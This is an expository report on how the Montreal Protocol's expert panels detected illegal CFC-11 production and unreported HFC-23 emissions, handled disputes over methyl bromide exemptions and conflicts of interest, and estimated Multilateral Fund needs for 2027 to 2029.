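### Tracing the source

Scientists can estimate the world's total emissions well from a station in the middle of the Pacific, but not where they come from. To find a source, they need a station such as Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, that is close enough downwind to detect separate plumes of pollution. They combine the size of each plume with weather records to work out which areas the air crossed and how much gas each area released.

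In 2019 a team led by Matt Rigby of the University of Bristol applied this method to eastern Asia. According to the summary in TEAP (2019), emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, mainly because of increases in Shandong and Hebei provinces. The team attributed at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise to eastern China and found no significant increase in any other area that stations covered adequately. The Scientific Assessment Panel later put eastern China's share at 60 per cent, plus or minus 40 points. The evidence that eastern China was a major source is strong, but the rest of the rise could have come from almost anywhere without a station nearby.

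Atmospheric scientists could estimate how much gas was escaping and roughly where, but not who was buying it or why. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/3* of November 2018, the parties had asked the Scientific Assessment Panel for a summary and TEAP for information on possible sources. TEAP set up a task force of its own members, committee experts and outsiders. The task force produced a preliminary report for a working group of governments in mid-2019 and a final report in September.

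The task force considered whether any former users of CFC-11 would have a reason to return to it. Aerosol makers would not, because hydrocarbons cost much less. A few large air-conditioning systems still ran on CFC-11, but too few to matter. Makers of insulating foam had more reason to return, because many had moved to a substitute, HCFC-141b, that became scarce and expensive after developing countries began to phase out HCFCs in 2013. They could go back to CFC-11 with slight changes to their recipes. The foams committee had also obtained a copy of an offer to sell CFC-11 at $2,200 a tonne. The treaty's later controls on HCFCs may therefore have helped to create a market for CFC-11, which it had already banned.

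Emissions measured in the air also understated the violation, because they didn't include the CFC-11 still held in foam. For every 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 that escapes during the manufacture of closed-cell foam, at least 3,000 tonnes stay in the product. At that ratio, 13,000 tonnes of extra emissions would mean about 52,000 tonnes of new production. TEAP used modelling to estimate new production at 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year from 2012 onwards.

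The engineers also considered 22 ways to make the chemical. The most likely were production in very small plants with minimal equipment and production in large plants built for related refrigerants. Small plants alone seemed unlikely to supply so much. After governments sent more information, the task force judged it less likely that producers had used large plants for HCFC-22, a common refrigerant, because authorities monitored those plants. It kept that route on its list because using the plants this way was technically easy. TEAP's assessment again depended partly on what governments said about their own controls.

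Industry experts found it hard to judge whether companies would break the law, as one edit in the final report shows. In the preliminary version, the task force had called it unlikely that multinational suppliers would risk their reputations by knowingly using CFC-11. In the final report, it crossed out that sentence and cited Volkswagen and Enron as large companies that had taken such risks.

TEAP concluded that the use of CFC-11 in closed-cell foam had probably resumed, but did not name any company. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2023), an advocacy group, reports that its own inquiries traced the emissions to illegal production and use in China's polyurethane foam industry, and that a nationwide enforcement campaign followed.

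### The later decline

According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, Stephen Montzka and Sunyoung Park showed governments preliminary data in 2019 suggesting that emissions were falling, both worldwide and from eastern China. Chipperfield and colleagues confirmed the fall. Global emissions dropped by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, returning to their 2008 to 2012 level, and eastern China accounted for about 60 per cent of the drop.

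Publicity and enforcement probably caused much of the fall in CFC-11 emissions, which were still high in 2018, the year Montzka and colleagues published, and had dropped sharply a year later. But two chemicals that can escape from CFC-11 plants had begun to decline in eastern China earlier: CFC-12 in about 2016 and carbon tetrachloride, the raw material, in about 2017. Some producers may therefore have stopped before anyone accused them.

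By 2019 the unreported production had added between 120,000 and 440,000 tonnes to emissions. The range is wide because nobody knows exactly how fast the old bank leaks. Chipperfield and colleagues expect the extra gas to delay the recovery of the ozone layer by 0.4 to 1.3 years worldwide and by up to about three years over Antarctica. More CFC-11 will leak from the new foam, but how much is hard to predict.

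The parties also looked at how the production had gone undetected under the treaty. Their 2019 follow-up, the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXI/3*, covered both the emissions and ways to strengthen enforcement.

### HFC-23, where the discrepancy remains

HFC-23 is an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22. It does not harm the ozone layer, but over a century a tonne of it warms the climate as much as 14,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A factory can burn it or release it into the air. Burning it costs money and earns the factory nothing unless someone pays for it.

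For some years, rich countries paid factories in developing countries to destroy HFC-23 under a United Nations carbon-credit scheme, the Clean Development Mechanism. The payments created a new reason to distort the figures. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Unchecked* describes evidence from 2010 that many plants had made exactly as much HCFC-22 and HFC-23 as was eligible for credits. Still, the destruction seems to have been real. *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley, Say and colleagues, 2020) found that measured emissions reached a low in 2009 and agreed well with the reports until 2012.

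The credits ran out by the end of 2014. China then reported that it had cut its HFC-23 emissions by 45 per cent in 2015, 93 per cent in 2016 and 98 per cent in 2017, and in October 2016 India ordered its producers to burn all their HFC-23. These two countries made three-quarters of the world's HCFC-22. If the reports were right, global HFC-23 emissions should have fallen by 87 per cent between 2014 and 2017, to about 2,400 tonnes a year. Instead they rose to 15,900 tonnes in 2018, the highest level on record. Stanley and colleagues calculated that China's reported cuts could be true only if India's emissions had risen by 690 per cent in two years, those of developed countries had risen by 780 per cent, or someone was secretly making enormous amounts of HCFC-22.

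Since 2020 the Kigali Amendment, the 2016 agreement to phase down HFCs, has required its members to destroy HFC-23 "to the extent practicable". *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (Adam, Western and colleagues, 2024) compared reported emissions with measurements of the air for 2021, the latest year with complete reports. Countries reported 2,800 tonnes, but the measurements indicated 15,500. By 2023 measured emissions had fallen to about 14,000 tonnes, still several times the reported level.

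Governments asked TEAP about these emissions in three successive decisions. TEAP responded in 2023, on how to improve the information about by-product emissions, and again in September 2024 and September 2025, according to the report list on the Ozone Secretariat's *Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP)* page. A panel of engineers can help by working out how much HFC-23 each industrial process should create. Adam and colleagues made a similar calculation for other possible sources, such as the manufacture of non-stick plastics and chemical reactions in the atmosphere. Even with the highest published estimates, these sources and the reported emissions came to only 4,600 tonnes, which left 10,900 tonnes unexplained.

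Either factories are destroying much less than governments report, or chemists have badly misjudged another source. Adam and colleagues think the first is more likely but do not rule out the second. TEAP is poorly placed to settle the question because its terms of reference bar it from judging whether national plans have succeeded, and because expertise in chemistry cannot show how many hours a factory ran its incinerator.

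No one else has settled the question either. Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* quotes an official named Seki as saying that the amounts countries report as destroyed are "taken at the face value". No cases of non-compliance were under investigation at the time.

### Why the air could contradict the reports

CFC-11 suits this kind of check unusually well because it has no natural source, lasts for about half a century and spreads around the world on the wind. Scientists can measure the world's total emissions from a few remote stations, without any data from producers. Two separate networks do this. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration runs one, and the other, the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment, has long-running stations in Ireland, California, Barbados, American Samoa and Tasmania. An AI company's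 internal test results can't be checked this way, because they leave no such trace outside the company.

The measured rise of 13,000 tonnes was evidence of a violation because governments had reported almost no production of CFC-11. In a year when companies could legally make it, the same rise would have looked like an ordinary change in the market. Confidential, unaudited figures were useful here because they committed governments to a number that an outsider could show to be wrong.

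Authorities still have to act on a contradiction between reports and measurements, which is harder for HFC-23 than it was for CFC-11. Any new production of CFC-11 for foam was illegal, and measurements pointed to two provinces where the authorities could look for it. HFC-23 is an unavoidable by-product of making HCFC-22 legally, the duty is only to destroy as much of it as is practicable, and eastern China accounts for only about a third of the gap between reports and measurements. India reported zero emissions from its HCFC-22 plants in 2021 and 2022, and Russia reported about as much as China in 2021, but no station is close enough to check either country's reports.

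The check was also slow. CFC-11 emissions began to rise in 2013, but the public did not learn of it until 2018. An earlier hint was that atmospheric CFC-11 kept declining at a constant rate after 2002, when the decline should have sped up as the foam bank shrank. Scientists could not fully explain why. It takes years to distinguish a small change in a global average from the effects of weather, and the delay gave the illegal producers time to fill a great deal of foam with CFC-11.

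The 1982 survey left out CFCs that factories used to make other chemicals, and their production is still hard to track. In *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product*, Bourguet and Lickley (2024) inferred from a statistical model that unreported production of these CFCs has been growing, along with CFCs made as by-products.

No air-monitoring network can detect smaller violations, since the uncertainty in the global CFC-11 estimate alone is thousands of tonnes. In June 2020 Chinese authorities caught a chemical company in Henan province that had illegally made 10.7 tonnes of HCFC-22. They fined it a million yuan and destroyed the equipment. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information on illegal trade (production and consumption) reported by parties*, the authorities had acted on a tip from a whistle-blower in the industry.

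## Methyl bromide and the ozone panel's conflict-of-interest rules

Companies that used CFCs lent good engineers to the ozone panel because they needed substitutes. But many growers who used the pesticide methyl bromide wanted to keep it, and the firms that made it had no substitute to sell. TEAP's committee on methyl bromide quarrelled in public, and in 2003 governments were so divided over its advice that they had to call an extra meeting. They then ordered a review of the committee's membership, expertise and conflict-of-interest forms. TEAP's current conflict-of-interest rules, which the parties adopted in 2012, deal with many of the same problems.

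### The ban and the test for exemptions

Methyl bromide is a toxic gas that growers use to fumigate soil before planting and exporters use to treat stored food and cargo. It kills moulds, insects and the tiny worms that attack roots, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004), and producers made about 76,000 tonnes of it for agriculture in 1991. The United States was the largest user, and about half of its methyl bromide went to tomatoes in Florida and strawberries in California.

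The parties put methyl bromide under the treaty in 1992. Five years later they agreed that developed countries would stop using it by 2005 and developing countries by 2015. The ban does not cover quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, which keeps pests from crossing borders with traded goods.

Some growers said from the start that they could not manage without methyl bromide. In a correction to its April 1997 report, TEAP called strawberries one of the largest and most technically challenging uses. Dutch growers already used steamed artificial soil instead, but Californian growers maintained that methods from other regions did not suit their situation.

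The parties therefore allowed critical-use exemptions. Their 1997 decision on these, reprinted in UNEP's *Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee* (2004), set a test with two parts, and a use has to meet both:

- Without methyl bromide for that use, there would be a significant market disruption.
- The user has no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment and suits the crop and the circumstances.

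Even then, a country may produce or import new methyl bromide only if users have taken every feasible step to reduce their use and emissions, existing stocks are too small, and the country is making an appropriate effort to develop and approve alternatives. The parties asked TEAP to review all of this except the market disruption, which each government judges for itself.

The committee had to apply the "economically feasible" test even though nobody had settled what the term meant. In 2003 governments considered a threshold of $24 per kilogram, weighted for damage to ozone, but could not agree on the number or the approach.

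### The complaint of 1997

Members had quarrelled over the committee's advice long before the ban took effect. In August 1997, a few weeks before governments were to vote on the date of the ban, 22 members complained in a letter to UNEP that their draft report had been "unilaterally rewritten". New Scientist reported the letter (Pearce, 1997, *UNEP accused of falsifying Methyl Bromide Data*). Farmers Weekly's *Row over plans to ban pesticide* (1997) reported a similar accusation that week, citing The Times.

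The members objected most to a statement that the world could cut its use of methyl bromide by 75 per cent by 2001. Chris Bell, a British government scientist, told Pearce that the figure had "appeared from nowhere". A warning about the lack of practical alternatives for dried fruit, nuts, spices and processed foods had disappeared. Colin Smith, of the pest-control company Rentokil, resigned in protest. He blamed the United States, which had passed a law banning methyl bromide from 2001 and was pressing other countries to do the same.

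Jonathan Banks, the Australian scientist who chaired the committee, admitted that parts of the report had changed but denied deceiving anyone. He said he was "horrified and disgusted" by the pressure and misinformation from some of the industry's defenders. Maria Nolan, a British official on the committee, denied that anyone had subverted the science, though she agreed that many people thought the United States had driven the agenda.

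Pearce's article does not establish who was right about the 75 per cent figure. But the protesters included government scientists as well as industry employees, so the protest was not only an attempt to defend a product. The rules already barred TEAP from rewriting a committee's findings, but that did little to help members who distrusted their own chair.

### The deadlock of 2003

In 1997 critics accused the committee of being too hard on methyl bromide, but by 2003 most of the criticism was that it was too lenient.

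Governments had asked for exemptions totalling 15,838 tonnes for 2005, the first year of the ban. For each request, TEAP could "recommend" approval or say it was "unable to recommend" it. If a government had sent too little information, TEAP was "unable to assess" the request and asked for more.

In October 2003 the panel added a fourth verdict, "noted", for cases where the committee could not work out why an alternative would fail but had accepted the government's statement that it would. According to UNEP's *Report of the First Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2004), this verdict applied to 47 requests from nine governments, for 10,514 tonnes. So for about two-thirds of the tonnage, the committee had in effect repeated governments' own claims about whether alternatives existed. In *Balancing Expertise* (2019), a study of the dispute, Pia Kohler attributes the impasse to the committee's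 refusal to rule on these claims.

The parties met in Nairobi in November 2003 but could not agree on exemptions for methyl bromide. The growers who wanted them were mostly in North America and Europe and produced strawberries, melons, peppers and tomatoes, according to UNEP's *Decision on Ozone-Damaging Pesticide Deferred into 2004* (2003). The United States wanted to increase its methyl bromide production by nearly 30 per cent, CBS News reported. The parties did agree at the same meeting to exempt 3,268 tonnes of CFCs for medical inhalers, a fifth of the 1996 amount.

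Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *1st Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol (ExMOP-1)* (2004) describes the main disagreement as between the United States and the European Community. The Europeans wanted annual reviews, smaller exemptions each year, and a review process better protected from governments and special interests. The Americans wanted multi-year exemptions and were content with the existing review process. Developing countries that had given up methyl bromide early feared that their farmers would lose sales to competitors who still had it.

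The parties told the panel to drop the "noted" category and sort those requests into the other three. Governments could send more information until the end of January 2004, and the committee met in California in February. It then recommended 44 of the 47 requests in whole or in part, for a total of 8,511 tonnes, about four-fifths of the amount in dispute.

Some of these recommendations may have been based on the new information. But Banks told governments that when the committee could not verify a claim with its own expertise, it had given the country the "benefit of the doubt". The committee also had to recommend a substantial number of requests where an alternative existed but national or local regulations did not allow growers to use it.

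### The extraordinary meeting

The parties met again in Montreal from 24 to 26 March 2004, for the treaty's first extraordinary meeting. Outside the hall, a member of the committee set up a table of vegetables, melons, pistachios and dates that farmers had grown without methyl bromide. According to Kohler, the member was protesting against the committee's recommendation to approve most of the exemptions.

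A representative of California's strawberry growers asked for 1,542 tonnes of methyl bromide, more than TEAP had recommended. He said that his members already used alternatives on over 30 per cent of their land, but that local regulations, soil types and steep slopes limited how fast they could convert the rest. Banks replied that the argument was strong and agreed with the higher figure.

The European Community's representative objected that growers from countries without anyone in the room might have made the same case. He asked what procedure the panel was following. Banks later explained that he had only repeated the growers' number and had not meant to endorse it. He added that the committee could not change its recommendations in the middle of a meeting. The parties sent the request to the committee's next session, but decided themselves to grant Spain an extra quantity for strawberries.

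Neither account of the meeting suggests that Banks had a personal interest in strawberries, so a disclosure form would not have prevented the lobbying. A procedural objection stopped it. The objection worked because the lobbying took place in front of other governments, whereas the committee did its own work in private.

Eleven governments received exemptions totalling 13,256 tonnes for 2005, close to what TEAP had recommended. To reach a deal, the parties set separate limits on use and on new production. They capped new production at 30 per cent of a country's 1991 level, and any country with a larger exemption had to take the rest from its stockpile. The United States could make or import 7,659 tonnes, nearly two-thirds of all the new methyl bromide the parties allowed.

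Many governments were still unhappy. About 30 countries and the European Union declared that they would limit methyl bromide to strictly necessary uses. The United States and eight others stated for the record that TEAP and the committee must not apply standards the parties had not approved. A month later, a British minister told Parliament that methyl bromide "should not be phased back in by excessive critical uses" (Hansard, 2004).

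Earth Negotiations Bulletin warned that, in the longer term, governments might come to see the committee as the best place to win policy arguments, because the parties had accepted its recommendations almost unchanged.

### Who sat on the committee

The parties also ordered a review of how the committee worked, to be done by twelve developed and twelve developing countries in Geneva that July. It was scheduled just before a wider meeting where the exemptions were again a major issue (IISD 2004). The treaty's secretariat prepared a background paper, and its details are more useful than general complaints about expert committees.

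The committee had 39 members, 12 of them from developing countries. TEAP's goal was about half. Eleven members had served for ten years or more. The affiliations that UNEP lists break down as follows:

| Affiliation | Members |
|---|---|
| Government research institutes, regulators and aid agencies | 21 |
| Consultants, including one at a horticultural firm | 8 |
| Universities | 5 |
| International organisations | 2 |
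| Fumigation companies | 2 |
| Fumigation technology association | 1 |

No member worked for a company that made methyl bromide, although the list does not name the consultants' clients. Five members worked for the US government, three of them at the Department of Agriculture, in a year when the United States made by far the largest request.

Almost nobody received a salary for this work. The treaty's trust fund paid travel costs for members from developing countries, at about $55,000 a meeting for eleven people. Members from developed countries had to find their own funding, normally from the government, organisation or company that employed them. A scientist without such an employer would have found it hard to attend. The trust fund made an exception for the February 2004 session and paid for most members, and the secretariat suggested that governments consider paying more often. The secretariat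 also raised the possibility of paying for two or three members to make field visits to see whether an alternative suited a particular farm.

For exemption requests, the committee had its own disclosure system on top of TEAP's yearly declaration. Each member filled in a form that listed the requests in which he or she had an interest and classified each interest under one of 13 types. These ranged from working for the applicant, or holding a patent that would pay out, to simply living in the country that had made the request, which members did not have to declare. Someone who promoted a competing product had an interest too. The co-chairs checked the classification and chose one of three responses:

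- The member left the room and took no part.
- The member stayed but spoke only to answer specific technical questions.
- The member took part fully.

Members who had helped prepare a request, or had a financial or professional interest in its outcome, had to stay out of all discussion of it. The system was sensible because it applied to one request at a time, so a scientist who had advised Spanish growers could still judge a request from Canada. But it relied on members to report their own interests and on two co-chairs to check forms for dozens of requests.

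The committee also handled confidential data about growers. Its handbook asked governments to mark what was confidential and to combine similar requests so that readers could not trace figures to one producer. In 2004 TEAP proposed that if it could not write a report without revealing confidential information, the government concerned should either release the information or accept a report that did not use it. That would have made the effect of secrecy on a report explicit, and a panel could tell its readers when a government had chosen to withhold its evidence.

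### Gareau's critique

The sociologist Brian Gareau argues that the panel's openness to industry experts helped companies and powerful governments delay the phase-out of methyl bromide. The large CFC producers could profit from substitutes, he writes, but the methyl bromide producers joined the committee in the 1990s with no plans to sell substitutes. Banks himself pointed out that they had no business interest in alternatives. Producers and many users pushed the committee to find that no alternatives existed, and its 1994 report was rather vague. Gareau cites Parson's observation that the panel's leaders met the obstruction over methyl bromide that they had expected from CFC producers in 1989.

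Gareau also blames the exemption test. To keep using a CFC, a country had to show that the use was necessary for health or safety or was critical for the functioning of society. For methyl bromide, it had only to show a significant market disruption and no feasible alternative, which shifted the question to the incomes of particular growers. The United States relied on university research on that question that the California Strawberry Commission had helped to pay for. Other economists estimated much lower costs. Gareau reports that by 2009 the United States held more than 90 per cent of the world's exemptions by weight.

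The argument for keeping people who had worked with fumigants is that nobody could have judged these requests without practical knowledge. A fumigant that works in sandy soil may fail in clay, and a grower on a steep slope may be unable to apply it. In 2004 the parties asked for members with "practical and first-hand experience", particularly of replacing methyl bromide. With the "noted" requests, the committee already knew too little about local conditions to contradict a government, and removing these people would have left it knowing even less. Some delegates drew this conclusion at the time and wanted more money and support for the committee, so that it would depend less on what governments sent.

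Gareau is persuasive about incentives. Customers and competitors could check one another on the solvents committee, but methyl bromide's producers and many of its users shared an interest in finding that there was no substitute. His point about the test is also strong. The parties had left market disruption to governments, so the committee could not have ruled on it, whoever its members were.

The claim that industry dominated the committee fits the 1990s better than 2004, when more than half the members held government posts and only two worked for fumigation companies. By then industry had other ways to influence the result. Growers paid for research that supported national requests, and both the Strawberry Commission and Great Lakes Chemical, a methyl bromide producer, sent people to the Montreal meeting. A government scientist may also feel pressure from a ministry that has asked for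 an exemption, a conflict of interest that people looking for corporate influence can easily miss.

A panel therefore needs members with practical experience, but the kind of experience matters a great deal. Someone who has replaced methyl bromide on a large farm knows as much about soil and pests as someone who sells the chemical, and has less reason to conclude that replacement is impossible.

### The rules of 2012

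TEAP's older code of conduct required members to disclose relevant business and financial interests every year, but it did not define a conflict of interest or set out what should happen when a member had one. The parties added both in 2012 with Decision XXIV/8, which UNEP's *TEAP Primer* still gives as the latest version of the rules. The rules apply to TEAP, its committees and its task forces, and members must agree to them in writing before they can serve.

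UNEP's text of the decision defines a conflict of interest as a current interest of a member, or of the member's partner or dependant, that a reasonable person would think significantly impairs the member's objectivity, appears to do so, or gives a person or organisation an unfair advantage. The member's belief in his or her own honesty therefore does not settle the matter. An employer's stake does not automatically create a conflict, because the impairment has to be significant. The guidelines deliberately give no complete list of conflicts, so somebody has to judge each case.

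The rules cover only current interests, which include a pending job application but not the chance that a member might apply one day. They exclude past interests that have ended and cannot reasonably affect the present assessment. The second condition leaves some room to ask about interests such as a pension that depends on a former employer's success.

A strong opinion is not a conflict either. TEAP is supposed to include people with different views and affiliations and to balance them as far as possible. Banks's disgust at the industry's defenders would not have disqualified him under this clause, and neither would his colleague's table of melons. The clause is a good one because people who know a subject well usually have opinions about it, and a panel that excluded them would mostly lose its best members. But the conflict rules cannot correct a committee whose members all lean the same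 way, so a committee's balance depends on who appoints it.

Members must disclose their interests every year and report any material change within 30 days. The decision's examples include patents, shares, jobs, consultancies, research grants and advice to governments on carrying out the treaty. Members must also name whoever pays for their participation. Shares held through a general mutual fund do not count, because the member cannot choose them.

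A member may withhold information about an interest to protect national security or public safety, a court case, future intellectual property rights, or commercial, government or industrial secrets. The member must then declare that he or she has withheld something and stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics. This is fairer than forcing people to choose between keeping their employer's secrets and serving on the panel, and it removes any advantage in hiding a stake. However, the co-chairs cannot easily tell which topics are related to an undisclosed interest, so they have to trust the member to withdraw when necessary.

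When a member has a conflict, the panel can recuse them from both discussion and decisions on a defined area of work, from decisions only, or in some other way that suits the case. Recusal from decisions only is looser than the partial recusal the methyl bromide committee used in 2004, which allowed a member only to answer technical questions. Even a fully recused member may answer questions if the panel asks. That keeps useful knowledge available, though a skilled advocate could use the answers to influence the panel.

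The member and the co-chairs first try to settle any dispute by talking. They can consult an advisory body made up of the co-chairs of the governments' working group and the president of the bureau that runs the Meeting of the Parties. The advisory body meets only when needed, and its advice is confidential. If talks fail, TEAP can ask the head of the secretariat to choose an outside mediator.

If that fails as well, TEAP decides whether to recuse its own members, who include all the committees' co-chairs. Recusal takes a three-fourths majority, and the member concerned has no vote. On a panel of 20, 15 of the other 19 must agree, so five can block it. For an ordinary committee member, the committee's co-chairs decide, and the member can appeal to TEAP, where recusal again needs a three-fourths majority.

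TEAP can dismiss a member by a two-thirds vote, which on the same panel is 14 people, so it is formally easier to remove an expert from the panel than to keep an unwilling one out of a single topic. The drafters may have wanted to protect members from rivals who would use recusal to win an argument. A dismissed member can at least appeal to the governments.

### A declaration from 2026

The secretariat publishes members' declarations of interest online. Matthew Hall signed his on 12 January 2026, and it appears in UNEP's *Methyl Bromide TOC Members*. He advises the methyl bromide committee as a consulting expert rather than a regular member, but he has accepted the same rules. His subject is the fumigants that could replace methyl bromide in quarantine and pre-shipment treatment.

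Hall is head of plant-health and market-access affairs at Draslovka, a private company that makes three such fumigants: ethyl formate, hydrogen cyanide and ethanedinitrile. He declares the company's products as a proprietary interest and states that he owns no shares in any business with a stake in the committee's work. Draslovka pays for his participation. He also lists two technical reports on methyl bromide that he prepared for New Zealand's government in 2020 and 2021, and declares that he has withheld nothing.

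Hall's job is plainly a current interest. Whether it amounts to a conflict depends on the topic. Suppose the committee has to judge whether ethanedinitrile could replace methyl bromide on exported timber. A favourable finding could bring Draslovka new customers, and a reasonable person would probably doubt that its head of market access could be neutral. The finding might also give the company an unfair advantage over other suppliers. The committee would still want to hear from him about doses, safety and treatment times, so it would make sense to let him join the discussion but not the decision. If the topic were how much methyl bromide ports used last year, his interest would be weaker and he could perhaps take part fully.

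If Hall had been working on a fumigant that Draslovka had not yet announced, he could have left it off the form. He would then have had to declare the omission and stay out of every discussion of related treatments. The committee would have lost his help on a subject he knew unusually well.

Regular members can have as much at stake. Yu Bohong, who sits on the fire suppression committee, runs a Chinese company that makes fire-extinguishing agents. His declaration in UNEP's *Fire Suppression TOC Members* lists a small shareholding in the company and patents on making HFCs, and the company pays part of his costs. Elvira Nigido's employer, A-Gas, owns a TEAP-approved technology for destroying unwanted gases.

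Members interpret the form differently. Hall and Nigido declare their employers' products as proprietary interests. An Italian member whose employer makes HFC extinguishing systems declares none, although she names the employer and explains its business. On the methyl bromide committee, the president of a fumigation company describes his business at the top of the form, then states lower down that he has no employment or other positions. Both disclose their business ties elsewhere on the form, but a reader who checked only the list of interests would miss the most important one.

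### Where the rules are weak

TEAP's members judge one another's conflicts of interest. They know one another well, since some have served together for decades, and many have interests of their own. Daniel Verdonik, a co-chair of the fire suppression committee, is a vice-president of a fire-protection consultancy and owns shares in it. The US government pays for part of his work on TEAP, and an industry coalition pays for the rest with contributions from companies, recently including Chemours and BP. Ashley Woodcock, a co-chair of TEAP, chairs a unit that runs clinical trials of inhaled medicines with less climate impact. The unit has helped pay for his travel, according to UNEP's *TEAP Members*, although he states that he takes no part in the commercial side of the trials. Both men have disclosed these interests. But they may also have to decide whether a colleague's similar interest is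 a problem, and a strict ruling could later count against them.

Outsiders have only a small part in these decisions. The advisory body consists of government delegates, who can advise but cannot recuse anyone. The delegates also may not be neutral when the member in question comes from a country with a request before the committee.

The rules also barely cover members' career moves. An engineer can leave a chemical company, join a committee and return to the industry when the term ends, with no waiting period in either direction. The code of conduct forbids former members to take improper advantage of their old office, but it does not explain how anyone would enforce this. Strictly banning people who have worked in the industry would be worse, since it would exclude people like Adam Chattaway, a retired aerospace engineer who co-chairs the fire suppression committee after more than 36 years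 of work on halon replacements. Requiring members to list their jobs from the last few years would do much less harm and would let readers judge for themselves.

Closed meetings make this hard to check. The published pages show what members declared, but not whether anyone was recused, from which topic or to what degree. Outsiders can't tell whether a committee asked Hall to leave or let him draft the paragraph on his employer's product. There are good reasons for privacy, since companies would share less if competitors could watch, and members might defend their employers' positions more rigidly in public. But TEAP could publish a short list of recusals with each report without revealing what anyone said.

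Even perfect conflict-of-interest rules would not have prevented the deadlock of 2003. The rules govern the experts' interests, but the evidence behind the disputed requests came from governments that wanted the exemptions. A committee with no conflicts would have received the same evidence and still had to decide whether to believe it.

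## How the ozone panel answers a question within a year

The deadlock of 2003 was unusual. Normally TEAP answers the parties' questions in time for their next yearly meeting. It did so even in 2019, when they asked who might be using newly made CFC-11.

### The reports and their timing

Each year, a working group of governments meets in June or July to prepare for the parties' meeting near the end of the year. TEAP times its reports for both meetings, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat.

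TEAP publishes a progress report every May or June. In it, the committees describe new developments in their sectors, and TEAP answers any requests that do not need a separate volume. TEAP also publishes a table of the expertise it has and the expertise it still needs, so that governments know whom to nominate.

TEAP writes separate reports on larger requests. Some requests recur, such as those for reviews of exemptions or of ways to destroy unwanted chemicals. For one-time requests, TEAP can appoint a task force, which may include outsiders and needs the parties' approval only if it lasts more than a year.

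The remaining reports follow a fixed schedule. Every four years, for the assessment under Article 6, each committee writes its own report, then TEAP writes one for the whole panel. A year later, the co-chairs of all three ozone panels condense the panels' findings into a synthesis. TEAP also reviews alternatives to HFCs every five years and estimates every three years how much money developing countries will need to comply with the treaty.

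These schedules can coincide. The Ozone Secretariat lists seven volumes of TEAP reports for 2023, including two rounds of methyl bromide reviews, two reports on funding and one on HFC-23.

### The calendar for a critical-use request

A government that wants a critical-use exemption for methyl bromide must apply by 24 January. The methyl bromide committee publishes its first findings in May, and governments discuss them in June or July. The applicant can then send more information before the committee makes its final recommendation, and the parties decide at the end of the year. In 2024 the committee's interim report came out in May and its final report in August.

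The two rounds let the committee ask for missing evidence before it commits itself. This is useful because, as in 2003, much of the evidence comes from the government that wants the exemption. But the parties do not decide on a late request until the following year, so a government that applies in February may wait 21 months.

In an emergency, governments can use a separate route to seek authorisation to use methyl bromide or another banned chemical, or to transfer an existing essential-use exemption. The committee that covers the use handles the request.

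### How much money the Multilateral Fund needs

The Multilateral Fund pays developing countries the extra cost of complying with the Montreal Protocol, such as the cost of converting a factory to a new refrigerant. Developed countries supply the money and agree on a new budget every three years. By the end of 2025 the fund had approved $4.38 billion for more than 10,000 projects. To set the budget for 2027 to 2029, the parties asked TEAP to estimate the need, and the work took a year:

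| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | The parties agree on the request |
| December 2025 | The task force consults members of the fund's Executive Committee |
| 23–26 February 2026 | The task force meets in Montreal |
| April 2026 | TEAP reviews the draft in Brussels |
| 21 May 2026 | TEAP publishes its first estimate |
| 13–17 July 2026 | Governments discuss it in Bangkok and ask for more analysis |
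| 7 September 2026 | Deadline for the supplementary report |
| 2–7 November 2026 | The parties decide in Kigali |

A group of governments was negotiating the terms of the request on 5 November 2025, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). The final text, reprinted in TEAP's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), gave detailed instructions. The parties wanted a method "informed by, but independent of" the fund's own business plan. They told TEAP to use the actual costs of past projects, not only the maximum prices the fund's Executive Committee had approved. They also wanted rough figures for the six years after 2029, a scenario for new air-monitoring stations, and the calculations in an appendix.

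The task force had 18 members and a consulting expert. Suely Carvalho, who once ran the UN Development Programme's work on the treaty, chaired it with Bella Maranion of the US Environmental Protection Agency. Sixteen of the 19 already served on TEAP or one of its committees. The other three had knowledge needed to answer the parties' questions. For example, the parties had asked about digital tools for refrigeration technicians, and one of the three advises companies on digital technology.

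For the chemicals that factories still use, the basic calculation is simple:

funding = Q × c × 0.85 × 1.096

Q is the number of kilograms a country still has to eliminate, and c is the cost of eliminating one kilogram. The task force subtracted 15 per cent because the fund does not pay for the foreign-owned share of a company, and added 9.6 per cent for the agencies that run the projects.

The result depends heavily on c. China still had to eliminate about 13.5 million kilograms of HCFCs in industrial and commercial refrigeration. Past projects there had cost $6.97 a kilogram, while the fund's guidelines allowed $15.21. The formula gives about $88 million at the lower price and $192 million at the higher one, using the figures TEAP showed governments in July. The choice of price accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between TEAP's low and high estimates for HCFCs, $451 million and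 $573 million.

The task force had too few past costs to do the same for HFCs, because countries had only just begun their HFC projects. It relied instead on the guidelines and its own experts' judgement. Timing affected the HFC estimate more than price did. If the fund began paying for the second stage of countries' HFC plans in 2027, the three-year total would be about $270 million higher than if it waited until 2030.

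Governments would decide when the money was spent, so the task force gave both versions of its estimate. Including $129 million for administration and national ozone offices, the estimate was between $1,282 million and $1,755 million. The task force warned that the total might be about 15 per cent too low because of two simplifications, the deduction for foreign ownership and the omission of some management costs.

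In July a group of governments met daily to agree on what else to ask. The Ozone Secretariat's *Suggestions for additional analysis in a supplementary report on the MLF replenishment* lists their requests. They wanted estimates based on what each country had received over the past six years, a low scenario that used the latest consumption data, a high scenario with more money for the countries with the lowest consumption, and more realistic assumptions about when countries would join the Kigali Amendment and carry out their projects. With help from the Ozone Secretariat, the task force had built a calculation tool so that governments could try out different assumptions themselves.

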